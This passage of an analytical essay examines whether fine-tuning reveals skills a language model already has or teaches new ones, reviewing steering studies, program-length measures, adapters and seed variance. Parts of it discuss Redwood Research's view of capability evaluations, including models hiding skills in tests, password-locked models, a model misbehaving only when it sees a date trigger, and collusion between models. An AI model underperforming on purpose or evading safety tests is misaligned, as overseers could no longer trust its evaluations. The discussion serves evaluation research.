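- Assembly: she had the parts and put them together in a new way. She knew about trumps from whist and about avoiding points from hearts, and this game uses both.
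- General learning ability: she picks up games of any kind quickly, and would have learned one with unfamiliar pieces almost as fast.

Only selection is purely elicitation. In assembly, the examples bring out parts of the skill that the model already has, but teach it to combine them. A model that learns quickly because of a general ability to learn may have had no part of the skill beforehand.

Counting bits can't show whether a model selected an existing skill or assembled a new one from parts it already had. Ten bits are enough to pick one existing skill out of 1,024, so selection could explain why a few examples are enough, but so could assembly. For example, ten yes-or-no rules might define a card game, such as whether there are trumps and whether aces are high. Ten bits then pick out one of 1,024 possible games. A player who understands all ten rules could start playing any of these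 games, even if she has played only five of them before.

Premise 3 also leaves out the training procedure, which is separate from both the examples and the model. The procedure calculates how to adjust billions of weights, and that calculation can produce something new from very little data, much as a short chess program can learn by playing against itself.

To tell the explanations apart, you could check whether the woman knows anything that the three hands didn't show her. If she knows that the jack of diamonds is worth minus ten points, but it never came up, she must have played before. You could also teach her a version in which low cards beat high ones. If she learns it just as fast, her quickness didn't come from familiarity with ordinary card games. The first test is hard to apply to LIMO or s1 because mathematics has few such arbitrary rules.

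### The case for prior possession and the case against

The best argument for selection is that untuned models often show signs of the skill, as Wang and colleagues' model did on the sail problem. Training on one geometry problem also improved that model's algebra. This is much easier to explain if the training made the model stop rambling and use the algebra it already had than if it taught the model to assemble algebra from parts.

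There is also a reason to expect selection to be fast. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a 2025 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers a model that does a task in ordinary use but not in tests. Little information may separate the two situations, so a few examples might be enough to make the model treat a test like ordinary use. Removing a model's refusals takes very few examples, and the essay suggests this is because "do not refuse" is a simple rule.

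The argument against a model already having the skill is that it may have had only the parts. Long multiplication consists of multiplying single digits, adding and carrying. A child who can do all three may still need someone to show her how to multiply 347 by 86. Similarly, a model that can do the individual steps doesn't necessarily have the skill.

Assembly can also look the same as elicitation in the measurements. Donoway and colleagues found that their pre-taught model needed far fewer bits to learn its task, but they may have taught it only a component of that task beforehand.

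Reliability makes the boundary harder to draw. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* defines capability by the probability that a model solves a problem within a compute budget. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) puts problems with an effectively zero chance of success at one end and reliably solvable ones at the other. Suppose that a solution has 30 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, independently of the others. It then solves the problem about once in 44,000 attempts, since

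$$0.7^{30} \approx 0.00002.$$

If training raises the success rate for each step to 98%, the model solves the problem 55% of the time. Training has created a capability if we judge by whole solutions, but if we judge by steps, the model could already do everything and has become more consistent. Both descriptions are accurate, so we can't say whether the skill was already there until we specify how reliable a model must be to have it.

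### What it means for a model to have a capability

The distinction between having an ability and being able to acquire it goes back at least to Aristotle's *On the Soul*. According to Aristotle, a person who has never studied grammar is a potential knower because people can learn such things. Someone who has studied it is a potential knower in another sense, because he can use his knowledge at will if nothing prevents him. The untaught person has to change through instruction, while the grammarian only has to start using what he knows. Aristotle writes that this "ought not to be called teaching but something else".

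This is close to the modern distinction between teaching and elicitation, but fine-tuned models are hard to classify as one or the other. A grammarian doesn't need ten worked examples before he can use his grammar. A model that fails with every prompt anyone has tried, then succeeds after ten examples, might be like a grammarian who is being kept from using his grammar, or like a student who learns very fast. The fast student, like the card player, has what some philosophers call a higher-order ability, meaning an ability to acquire another ability.

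Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to language models. A base model may fail a test of reasoning about other people's false beliefs because it can't answer in the required format, yet still give the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one. Such a result is better evidence than fast learning that the skill was already there, because it is measured before fine-tuning.

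Harding and Sharadin give a more exact account in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They propose that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A model counts as trying to add, for instance, if adding is the best explanation of its output, so the account doesn't assume that models have intentions.

Harding and Sharadin suggest a behavioural test for whether a model's output is an attempt at the task. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "What is" becomes "What is the sum of". A model told to output 57 whatever the question would also answer correctly, but it would fail the test because it would still output 57 after the numbers changed. To evaluate a capability, they would discard the outputs that weren't attempts and check whether the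 rest reliably succeed under some set of conditions, such as a particular prompt and sampling method.

Harding and Sharadin's account helps to distinguish failing to attempt a problem from attempting it and failing. When the small Qwen model wrote "Highlight" repeatedly, it wasn't attempting the problem, so the output isn't evidence that it couldn't do the mathematics. A model that sets out a solution but gets the arithmetic wrong has tried and failed. Fine-tuning that turns non-attempts into successful attempts looks like elicitation. If fine-tuning makes genuine attempts succeed more often, it may have taught the model something, although Harding and Sharadin note that asking a model to reason step by step can also improve its success rate without any training.

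Harding and Sharadin's account is less decisive about fine-tuning. They identify a model by its architecture and weights, so fine-tuning produces a second model, whose success does not count as the original's. They see no difference in kind between fine-tuning a model and training a new one that starts from the old weights. In a footnote, they add that if a model learns a task with very little compute relative to its original training, this is "indirect evidence" that it already had the ability. They also suggest that the amount of compute might indicate how hard the ability is to elicit.

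"Indirect evidence" seems the right description. On Harding and Sharadin's account, you would show that the original model already had the skill by finding conditions under which it succeeds, and fast fine-tuning only gives you a reason to look for them. Deciding which conditions to allow is still a problem. Harding and Sharadin say that requiring the model to try rules out prompts that simply give it the answer to repeat. But a model with a French–English dictionary in its prompt would pass their behavioural test for translating, because it would give a new answer for a new French word and the same answer for a reworded request, even though the dictionary supplied the vocabulary.

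*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists as an unsolved problem how to tell whether elicitation revealed a capability the model already had or was so heavily optimised that the model learned the capability from it.

### Looking inside the model

Another approach is to look for the skill in the model's internals. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) discusses the view that a capability is a real structure inside the model that causes its behaviour. If that view is right, researchers could compare the model before and after fine-tuning to see whether the structure was already there. The paper describes the view as demanding and places the burden of proof on its defenders.

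In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) studied models trained on tasks with explicit rules. They found that fine-tuning rarely altered a model's underlying capabilities and typically added a minimal change on top, which they call a "wrapper". The wrapper could make a capability seem lost, but the model used it again after a few steps of further training on a task that needed it. This is strong evidence that fine-tuning can hide a skill and quickly restore it, but these models, like the password-locked ones, had learned the skill before anyone hid it.

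*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) studies entity tracking, which means keeping track of things in a text and what is true of them. Models fine-tuned on mathematics do this much better than the original model. The researchers identified the circuit, or set of internal components, that carries out the task and found that it was largely the same before and after fine-tuning. The improvement came mainly from better handling of information about position. Fine-tuning therefore reused a complete skill, since the whole mechanism was already present and working. But because the original model could already track entities to some extent, the finding may not apply to a task that a model can't do at all.

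Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, compared base models with reasoning models trained from them. They tried to reproduce each reasoning model's advantage by steering its base model at the right moments.

They first used a reasoning model's internal activations to sort the sentences in its solutions into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result, backtracking or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards that sort of reasoning when added to its activations. The base model then wrote solutions by itself until the two models disagreed about the next token. At each disagreement, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to apply.

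They did this for four models trained by reinforcement learning, four distilled models (fine-tuned on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek R1), and one trained both ways. The table gives the results for two reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B. The base model's scores differed by no more than 0.1 points between the two comparisons.

| Test | Base model | Base model steered by RL model | RL model | Base model steered by distilled model | Distilled model |
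|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 78.4% | 97.6% |
| MATH500 | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 66.4% | 97.5% |
| Other MATH problems | 65.7% | 80.6% | 95.9% | 69.7% | 97.5% |

On average, steering recovered about 76% of the improvement from reinforcement learning but only 11% of the improvement from distillation. The 11% seems to include the model trained with both methods; the four models trained only by distillation average 8.5%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use operations it already has, while distillation also adds new operations or substantially changes the old ones.

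The distilled models are the closer comparison for small-sample fine-tuning, because LIMO and s1 also learned by imitating solutions. So the paper's title doesn't apply to them. But DeepSeek trained its distilled 32-billion-parameter model on 800,000 examples, and s1.1 matched it on AIME 2025 after training on only 1,000. Either a thousand solutions can cause most of the same internal changes, or the model didn't need those changes to do well on the exam. Venhoff and colleagues didn't test a model tuned on a thousand solutions, so we can't tell which.

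The figure for distillation may also be low because of the method. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that a better way of training the vectors might recover more. Recovery was higher for the larger distilled models, which they attribute to larger base models already having more of the operations.

Even the results for reinforcement learning don't show that the base models could already reason as well as the trained ones. The 76% average includes a half-billion-parameter model that reinforcement learning improved by only nine points on MATH500. For the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models, steering recovered 49% to 60% of the improvement on the two harder tests.

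The steered model also had a lot of help, and the steering could convey more than enough information to pass on an answer. Venhoff and colleagues argue that they steered too few tokens to do this, only about 12% in the 32-billion-parameter RL comparison. But in 1,000 tokens, choosing which 122 to steer can convey up to about 535 bits, and choosing among 15 vectors for each can convey about 480 more, while a three-digit answer takes about ten bits. Their control experiments are better evidence that the vectors produced real reasoning. Steering in random directions made the models worse than no steering, and choosing the kind of reasoning at random cut the recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%.

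That last control shows that much depended on choosing the right operation at the right time, which the reasoning model did. Someone who can steer, brake and change gear but doesn't know when to do each can't drive. If a base model has the operations but can't coordinate them, training that teaches it to do so has assembled a skill. Knowing when to backtrack, for example, is arguably a large part of being good at mathematics. Venhoff and colleagues instead describe this as deploying existing capabilities, not learning new ones.

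They also cite work from 2025 in which Ward and colleagues recovered 73% to 90% of reasoning performance with rank-1 LoRA adapters, the simplest kind. Such a small change suggests that the model reused most of its existing mechanisms. But some reuse is almost inevitable, because fine-tuning starts from the existing weights and usually changes them only slightly. Reuse would be good evidence that the model already had the skill if researchers found the complete mechanism in the original model and could make it work without guidance from the tuned one. The entity-tracking study comes much closer to meeting this standard than the steering experiments do.

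### When the format changes the result

A 2024 chess experiment showed that the result of fine-tuning can depend heavily on how the prompt presents the task. This calls into question an assumption made so far, that fine-tuning at least reveals how well a model can do a task.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI chat model, to choose good chess moves. Some prompts gave the game so far as a single block of standard chess notation, while others split it into separate messages, as if the user and the model were taking turns. Before fine-tuning, the model made illegal moves in about 5% to just over 25% of positions, depending on the prompt, even among prompts that nearly always produced something in the form of a chess move.

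After fine-tuning, the five versions of the single-block prompt gave very similar results, and the models often chose the same moves. You would expect this if training had brought out one existing skill. But the models trained on separate messages still made more illegal moves, and their moves differed more from those of the other models. None of the tuned models was as reliable as GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model that continues text instead of chatting. Without fine-tuning for chess, Instruct made illegal moves in about 0.1% of positions as White and 0.25% as Black.

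An evaluator who had tried only separate messages would therefore have underestimated the model. How well a model performs after fine-tuning in one format doesn't limit how well it could perform in another. More training or better settings might have closed the gap between formats, and critics suspected that OpenAI's fine-tuning service trained only a small adapter. Even so, an evaluator with a limited budget could easily underestimate a model in the same way.

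The result also makes it harder to say what counts as having a skill. A person who plays chess well can follow the game in either format after a little practice. GPT-3.5 had probably seen a huge number of games in standard notation, and its ability may have been closely tied to that notation. If so, it learned slowly from separate messages even though it could already play fairly well in another format. Learning speed is then only indirect evidence of whether a skill was already there, and slow learning in particular is weak evidence that it was absent.

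### When an upper bound is enough

Evaluators don't always need to know whether a skill was there beforehand. Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as one that gives an upper bound on how badly a model could behave in a particular deployment. If a model fails at a dangerous task even after evaluators train it hard on one, the failure is reassuring whether success would have come from an existing skill or a new one. If the training teaches the model something extra, the evaluation overestimates how badly the model could behave, which is safer than underestimating it.

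Redwood Research distinguishes two risks that such a bound might cover. The first is that people will make a model dangerous by modifying it or building software around it. For this risk, it hardly matters where the skill came from, as long as the evaluators are at least as capable as the people they are standing in for. The second is that something in real use will set off dangerous behaviour that didn't appear in testing. For this risk, it matters a great deal whether the model already had the skill, because a skill that the evaluators taught their own copy won't be in the deployed one if the company keeps the weights secure and doesn't train the model further.

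For example, an evaluator might want to know whether a model could evade safety tests by misbehaving only when it sees the date 2024. Redwood Research thinks that even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn to do this. Training on that exact task would make almost any model look dangerous, so the upper bound would be useless for telling models apart.

Evaluators can avoid teaching the model the test tasks by training it on different ones, but the model may then keep hiding its ability on the test tasks. Suppose they train on five of ten dangerous tasks and test on the other five. A model that underperforms only at colluding with other models will still underperform if collusion is among the test tasks. In practice, training Oak on a reasoning question did nothing to reveal its hacking ability.

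The bound also holds only if fine-tuning gets close to the best the model can do. Redwood Research gives several reasons why it might not. Human demonstrations are expensive, and the strategy they show may not be the best one for the model. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents check their score about eight times as often as people do, so training them to work like people could make them worse. A model that underperforms only rarely may also keep doing so, because correcting it would hardly lower the average loss.

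Redwood Research recommends testing the training method on models built to underperform by hiding the skill in several ways, and allowing a safety margin for imprecise elicitation. Evaluators should also repeat the tests as methods improve. That works while a company controls the weights, but once it has released them, it can't withdraw the model if a better method shows the old bound was wrong.

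## How the cases compare and where the criteria fail

Evaluators sometimes need to know whether a model had a skill before fine-tuning. The five proposed measures don't always give the same result, and researchers have rarely applied more than one of them to the same case. The table below compares the measures on six cases from earlier sections. Its second column gives the right answer where there are good independent grounds for one.

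"Measured" means researchers reported the quantity for that case. "Inferred" means the verdict follows from other figures they reported or from a closely related experiment. Each verdict is a judgement of whether a quantity looks small, because no measure has an agreed cut-off.

| Case | Right answer | Examples | Trained parameters | EDL | Program length | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
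| Chat style | Not known | Elicitation, measured | Elicitation, measured | Unknown | Elicitation, inferred | Elicitation, inferred |
| Competition mathematics | Not known | Elicitation, measured | Elicitation, inferred | Unknown | Elicitation, inferred | Elicitation, inferred |
| Corrupted solutions | Not known | Elicitation, measured | Elicitation, inferred | Unknown | Elicitation, inferred | Elicitation, inferred |
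| Unknown facts | Teaching | Teaching, measured | Teaching, inferred | No verdict, inferred | Teaching, inferred | Elicitation, inferred |
| Known hidden skills | Elicitation | Elicitation, measured | Elicitation, inferred | Unknown | Elicitation, inferred | Elicitation, inferred |
| Pre-taught multiplication | Elicitation | Unknown | Unknown | Elicitation, measured | Unknown | Unknown |

Only seven of the 30 entries are measured, and no case has measured entries for both examples and EDL. Many of the inferred entries come from the same few facts about how small the training set was, so the agreement across most rows is weaker evidence than it seems.

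The entries in the program-length column are inferred, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured neighbouring tasks, such as grade-school mathematics, but none of these six cases. The inference is very safe for a password-locked model, since a program only has to put the password in front of each question. Corrupted solutions have no program length of their own, because task complexity is defined for a task and a target score. Training on them is another way to look for a short program that does mathematics.

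The measures conflict most on unknown facts. If each of the roughly 6,000 questions in Gekhman and colleagues' training sets took 20 tokens, 50 passes came to 6 million tokens, compared with about 11 million for LIMA's 15 passes. By this estimate, teaching thousands of new facts took fewer training tokens than giving a model a chat style, and both look like elicitation when judged by relative compute.

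Counting examples works no better, because the corrupted sets contained 4,618 solutions, not far from 6,000. The two cases differ in how far the training carried over. Training on corrupted solutions improved the model's answers to new problems, while fine-tuning on some facts brought out at most 3.2% of the unknown facts that were not in the training set. The examples column therefore lists unknown facts as "teaching". EDL doesn't classify this case, because memorised facts don't help with new questions.

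A fine-tuning run can also be small in trained parameters but not in compute. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) trained a small Qwen model to reason further and further ahead without writing out the steps. It compared full fine-tuning with two sizes of adapter, the larger having eight times as many parameters. To reach the same level, the small adapter used 0.95 times as much compute as full fine-tuning, and the large one 0.85 times. An adapter saves some computation on each training step, but the small one needed 1.56 times as many steps. Each method was run only once, so the ratios are rough, but they are enough to show that the small adapter didn't save much compute.

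Even the definition of relative compute is unsettled for pre-taught multiplication. Donoway taught the model to multiply before measuring how fast it learned the main task. That earlier training could count as either pretraining or fine-tuning, and the ratio depends on the choice even though the model is the same.

### Memorising a million random pairs

Suppose a developer generates a million pairs of random six-digit numbers and trains a model to give the second number when shown the first. The model can't have known these pairs before training and can't work them out, so everything it learns about them is new.

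Each answer carries $\log_2 10^6 \approx 19.9$ bits, so the whole list comes to about 20 million bits, or 2.5 megabytes. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that language models can store 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a 32-billion-parameter model could hold 64 billion bits, and the list would take up about 0.03% of that capacity.

The amount of training needed depends on how many times the model has to see each pair. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, an adapter on a half-billion-parameter Qwen model stored 98% of 800 random sequences after about 1,280 passes. If a pair takes 15 tokens, 1,280 passes through a million pairs come to 19 billion tokens, about 0.1% of an 18-trillion-token pretraining run. Gekhman and colleagues' model learned its facts within 50 passes, and at that rate the share would fall to 0.004%.

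Lowering the cut-off doesn't solve the problem, because the developer can shorten the list. With 10,000 pairs and 50 passes, the share of compute is 0.4 parts per million, less than a third of the estimate for a run like s1's. Low relative compute is therefore not enough to show that fine-tuning elicited anything.

Reciting a list arguably isn't a skill, but a model can also use newly learned facts to succeed on new questions, as the argument for elicitation requires. For example, a model that has learned 10,000 pairs could be asked to add the numbers belonging to two different entries. There are nearly 50 million such questions, none of them in the training set. If the model can recall both numbers and write them down, it can use its existing ability to add them. It would then succeed far beyond its examples after very little training, although it had none of the necessary facts beforehand.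 Raghavendra and colleagues' two-step questions about recent news are a real case of this mixture of new facts and existing skill.

Program length handles the list better if one compares the shortest program that can use the pretrained model with the shortest that can't. Both need about 20 million bits (2.5 megabytes), so the model evidently contains nothing about the pairs. One length alone would be misleading, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues count a few megabytes as little information, and Olmo3-7B needed a longer program, 25 million bits, to reach its best score at following simple rules.

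### Learning chess from the rules

The program-length criterion also fails for AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that it used no human games, only the rules and a learning algorithm. Both are simple to describe, yet the resulting networks are large and play better than any person.

Suppose the rules of chess, the algorithm and the instructions for setting up a random network take 50 kilobytes, or 400,000 bits. That is a third as long as the program that took Olmo3-32B to 78.4% on grade-school mathematics. The chess program uses no pretrained model, so its short length can't be evidence that a pretrained model already had the skill. Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove that access to a model never makes the shortest program longer. The shortest program for strong chess is therefore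 at most 400,000 bits long with any model, including one with random weights.

The measure also fails in the opposite direction. A pretrained model that already plays superb chess can shorten the program by at most its full length, 400,000 bits. By Vergara-Browne and colleagues' definition, the model therefore contains at most 50 kilobytes of information about chess, however much of its network it uses to play.

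The restated hypothesis avoids part of this problem because it covers only complex tasks, meaning those that no short program can do without a model. Chess isn't complex in this sense, but grade-school word problems very probably are, since nobody could derive English vocabulary from a short list of rules. Competition mathematics in formal notation might be more like chess. Nobody can check, because researchers can't estimate the length of the shortest program that does a task without a model.

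AlphaZero's short program differs from a short prompt in how long it takes to run. According to DeepMind's published figures, AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess in nine hours, using 5,000 specialised processors to play them. A single processor would have needed about five years.

### Limiting the running time

The natural repair is to count only programs that finish in time. Time-bounded complexity adds a limit of $t$ steps to the earlier definition:

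$$C^t(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta,\ \text{time}(P_\theta) \le t\}.$$

If the limit is an hour on one processor, the self-play program no longer qualifies. A program without a pretrained model would probably have to contain a trained chess network, which takes up far more than 400,000 bits. Using a pretrained model that can play chess would then make the program much shorter, as one would expect.

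Finzi and colleagues similarly revise information theory. They argue that classical measures miss what AlphaZero learns because those measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Their alternative, epiplexity, measures how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. They define it formally through the model that gives the shortest description of the data within a compute limit. A simple estimate they use is the area between the loss curve and the final loss.

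EDL is almost the same area, except that it subtracts the loss on held-out examples and covers only the answers in a fine-tuning set. It is already limited by computation in a practical sense, because it measures what a model absorbed in one actual training run. Epiplexity is a measure of data, though, and Finzi and colleagues don't use it to decide what a model knew beforehand.

One problem with the time limit is that the answer depends on which $t$ is chosen. A limit of a few seconds allows prompts and ready-made adapters, but excludes every program that fine-tunes the model on stored examples. A limit of five years on one processor again allows self-play. Another problem is that the limit could apply to preparing the model, to answering each question or to both, and these give different results.

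A time limit also weakens the guarantee that switching programming systems adds at most a fixed number of bits. Those bits encode a simulator of the other system, but a simulator is slow, so a program that meets the limit on one system may miss it on another. How much a model contains then depends on the observer and their computer. Finzi and colleagues accept this dependence as an essential property of information. For instance, the output of a good pseudorandom generator is noise to anyone who lacks the seed and can't search through all the possible seeds.

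With a limit of $t$ steps, the shortest program is computable in theory, since one could run every possible program for $t$ steps, starting with the shortest. This is infeasible in practice because the number of programs as long as Olmo3-32B's 4,358-bit one has over 1,300 digits.

### Choices that change the result

Even without such counterexamples, a result can depend on how the experimenter ran the training. Program length and the number of trained parameters are minimums, so poor tuning can only make a skill look harder to reach than it is. Poor tuning can shift EDL in either direction. A low learning rate raises it, but stopping too early can lower it, because the high final loss is subtracted for every example.

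*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* shows that the learning rate can greatly affect how much an adapter stores. On the half-billion-parameter Qwen model, an adapter on the attention layers stored 0.53 bits per parameter at one learning rate and nothing at a rate three times higher. An adapter on the feed-forward layers stored nearly the same amount at both rates, 2.27 and 2.29 bits per parameter. In a smaller model with random weights, training one additional number, the overall scale of the output, raised an adapter's storage from 0.71 to 3.23 bits per parameter. That adapter had about 197,000 parameters, so the additional number barely changed the parameter count.

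The choice of tokens to score affects EDL in particular. When a model trains on corrupted solutions, EDL measures how well it learns to predict more of them. Li and colleagues' model trained on random digits could have had a large EDL from learning the layout and phrasing, even though its mathematics score fell to 2.7%. To learn anything about the model's mathematical ability from such a run, a researcher would need to score correct answers, which the training set doesn't contain.

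A higher target score makes any skill look less accessible. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, closing 95% of the gap to full fine-tuning took at least ten times as many trained parameters as closing half of it. But the relationship between parameters and score was fairly stable, and it held even when the models used more computation to answer.

All the measures should depend on the base model because they are meant to detect its prior skill, but they can also differ between models that have equally little of it. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, each random sequence carries exactly 704 bits. Before training, the half-billion-parameter Qwen needed 1,068 bits on average to encode one, and the much smaller Pythia-70M needed 1,958, because both assigned probabilities suited to ordinary text. Neither model had any prior information about the sequences,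 but learning that all the permitted tokens were equally likely could reduce the average for new sequences by 364 bits for Qwen and 1,254 for Pythia. EDL would count that reduction as learning. Donoway and colleagues' result that random labels give an EDL of zero therefore depends on the model starting with sensible probabilities.

### The effort behind a small training set

None of the five measures includes the work of finding good examples. Wang and colleagues' best single problem came from a set of 1,209. Choosing one item from 1,209 can convey about ten bits beyond what the problem itself contains. For s1, choosing 1,000 solutions out of 59,000 can convey about 7,300 bits. That is far less than the estimated 4.7 million bits in the solutions' text, but the choice had a large effect. Depending on how Muennighoff and colleagues chose the 1,000 solutions, the model's score ranged from 26.7%,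 which is no improvement, to 50.0%.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) took the search much further in *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* They started with 50 to 200 passages of web text, each up to 2,048 tokens long. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers before processing it, and the researchers adjusted these numbers directly. At each step, they calculated how training on the current version would change the model's loss on a reference set, then adjusted the numbers to lower that loss. The resulting numbers no longer correspond to readable text.

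With 50 passages, fine-tuning on the original text raised Llama-3.2-1B's score on MATH from 32.7% to 33.0%, and fine-tuning on the adjusted version raised it to 34.2%. These gains are small, and part of the difference may be noise. The amount of information the adjusted passages can hold matters more for counting examples. Llama-3.2-1B represents each token as 2,048 numbers, so at 16 bits per number, 50 full passages take up about 420 megabytes. "Fifty examples" could describe either that much data or a few dozen pages of text.

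The search is less of a problem for program length, because a program of 4,358 bits can't supply more than 4,358 bits about the task, however long someone spends looking for it. The search only makes it misleading to say that anyone could have adapted the model so easily.

### Differences between seeds and samples

A random seed sets the random parts of a training run, such as the order of the examples and an adapter's starting values. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce very different results, and the evidence suggests that this variation is often a bigger problem than the choices above.

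In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers trained adapters to make language models reason in Greek. With a 35-billion-parameter model, accuracy varied more between seeds than with any change to the data or the training recipe. The researchers estimated that they would need about 11 seeds for each version to detect their largest effect, 6.3 percentage points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points.

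LIMO's score on AIME 2024 rose by 5.8 points when Ye and colleagues doubled the training set from 400 to 800 examples. If LIMO's runs varied as much as the Greek ones, it would take about a dozen runs at each size to be confident that the extra examples helped. The larger jump, from the untuned model's 16.5% to 63.3%, would be too big for that variation to explain. The Greek experiments used a model that activates only some of its weights for each token, and the researchers don't know whether that makes the results depend more on the random seed.

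Some behaviours varied much less than accuracy across the same three seeds. The model always reasoned in Greek, and its reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words long. This fits the idea that fine-tuning settles style quickly and reliably. But the share of responses that gave no answer in the requested form ranged from 3% to 41%, so fine-tuning does not settle every aspect of format reliably.

Older and smaller models also vary between training runs. *Persuasion Index* (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 model that classifies text, on identical data with ten different random seeds. On one dataset, its accuracy averaged 69.7% with a standard deviation of 13.9 points. On another, accuracy varied by only 2.2 points, but the share of true cases that the model caught varied by 25.6 points, and one run caught none. Runs with similar accuracy can therefore differ widely in what the model has learned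 to do.

The evidence about very small training sets is less direct. *Is More Data Worth the Cost?* (2026) reports that the variation between seeds shrank rapidly as researchers trained a tiny language model on larger samples of its data, which implies that results from small samples are the least reliable. Niyigaba and colleagues tried to unlock one model five times, and their results had a spread of 32 points either way, which suggests the same is true of larger models.

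Claims about fine-tuning on a few examples need to be tested across many tasks, data sizes and random samples. *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) does this for one model, Llama 3.1 8B. It covers 30 tasks with seven amounts of data, from 50 to 5,000 examples, and repeats each combination with three random samples, for a total of 630 runs. By comparison, LIMO and s1 each rely mainly on one chosen training set, although both papers also test some alternatives.

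### Rankings and thresholds

For a fixed base model and training method, most of the measures can rank tasks. If one task needs ten examples and another needs a thousand to reach the same score, the model already had more of what the first task requires, or at least could learn it more easily. EDL ranks tasks more fairly than a count of examples, and program length can also compare different ways of adapting a model. Relative compute gives the weakest ranking, since the order of two models may reverse just because one company pretrained its model on more irrelevant text.

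Classifying a case as "elicitation" or "teaching" requires a threshold, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to set one for program length. Their comparison between pretrained and random weights at least has a natural zero, because if the pretrained weights help no more than random ones, pretraining has contributed nothing. Anthropic's former 1% rule and the European Commission's one-third rule set thresholds for compute, but neither organisation proposed its figure as a test of where a skill came from.

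EDL gives two possible criteria for telling elicitation from teaching. The first is whether EDL per example falls or rises as the training set grows. It requires no particular number, but learning a format can make it misleading. The second is the number of bits per trained parameter at which adapters begin to do worse than full fine-tuning. Donoway and colleagues' limits for elicitation and teaching are only a factor of ten apart at their closest, and moving an adapter to different layers can change its storage more than fourfold, so there is little room for error. *Bits That Count* reports that such limits reliably predict when adapters will fall behind, but that is different from predicting whether the model already had the skill.

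Pre-taught multiplication is the only case where either candidate has been tested against a known answer. Both changed in the expected direction, but that result doesn't give an error rate for any cut-off.

Nobody has yet validated a threshold on a set of models already known to have or lack the skill being tested. Combining existing cases wouldn't be enough. Hofstätter and colleagues' locked models certainly have their hidden skills, and Gekhman and colleagues' model almost certainly lacked the facts classified as unknown, but a threshold that separated these cases might only be separating skills from facts. A proper test would need pairs of models that differ only in whether they have learned the skill, across several tasks and seeds, and researchers would have to fix the threshold before looking at the results.

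It would also need many models that lack the skill, because quick learning is strong evidence that a model already had the skill only if models without it rarely learn quickly. If 20 models without the skill were all classified correctly, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 models with no errors.
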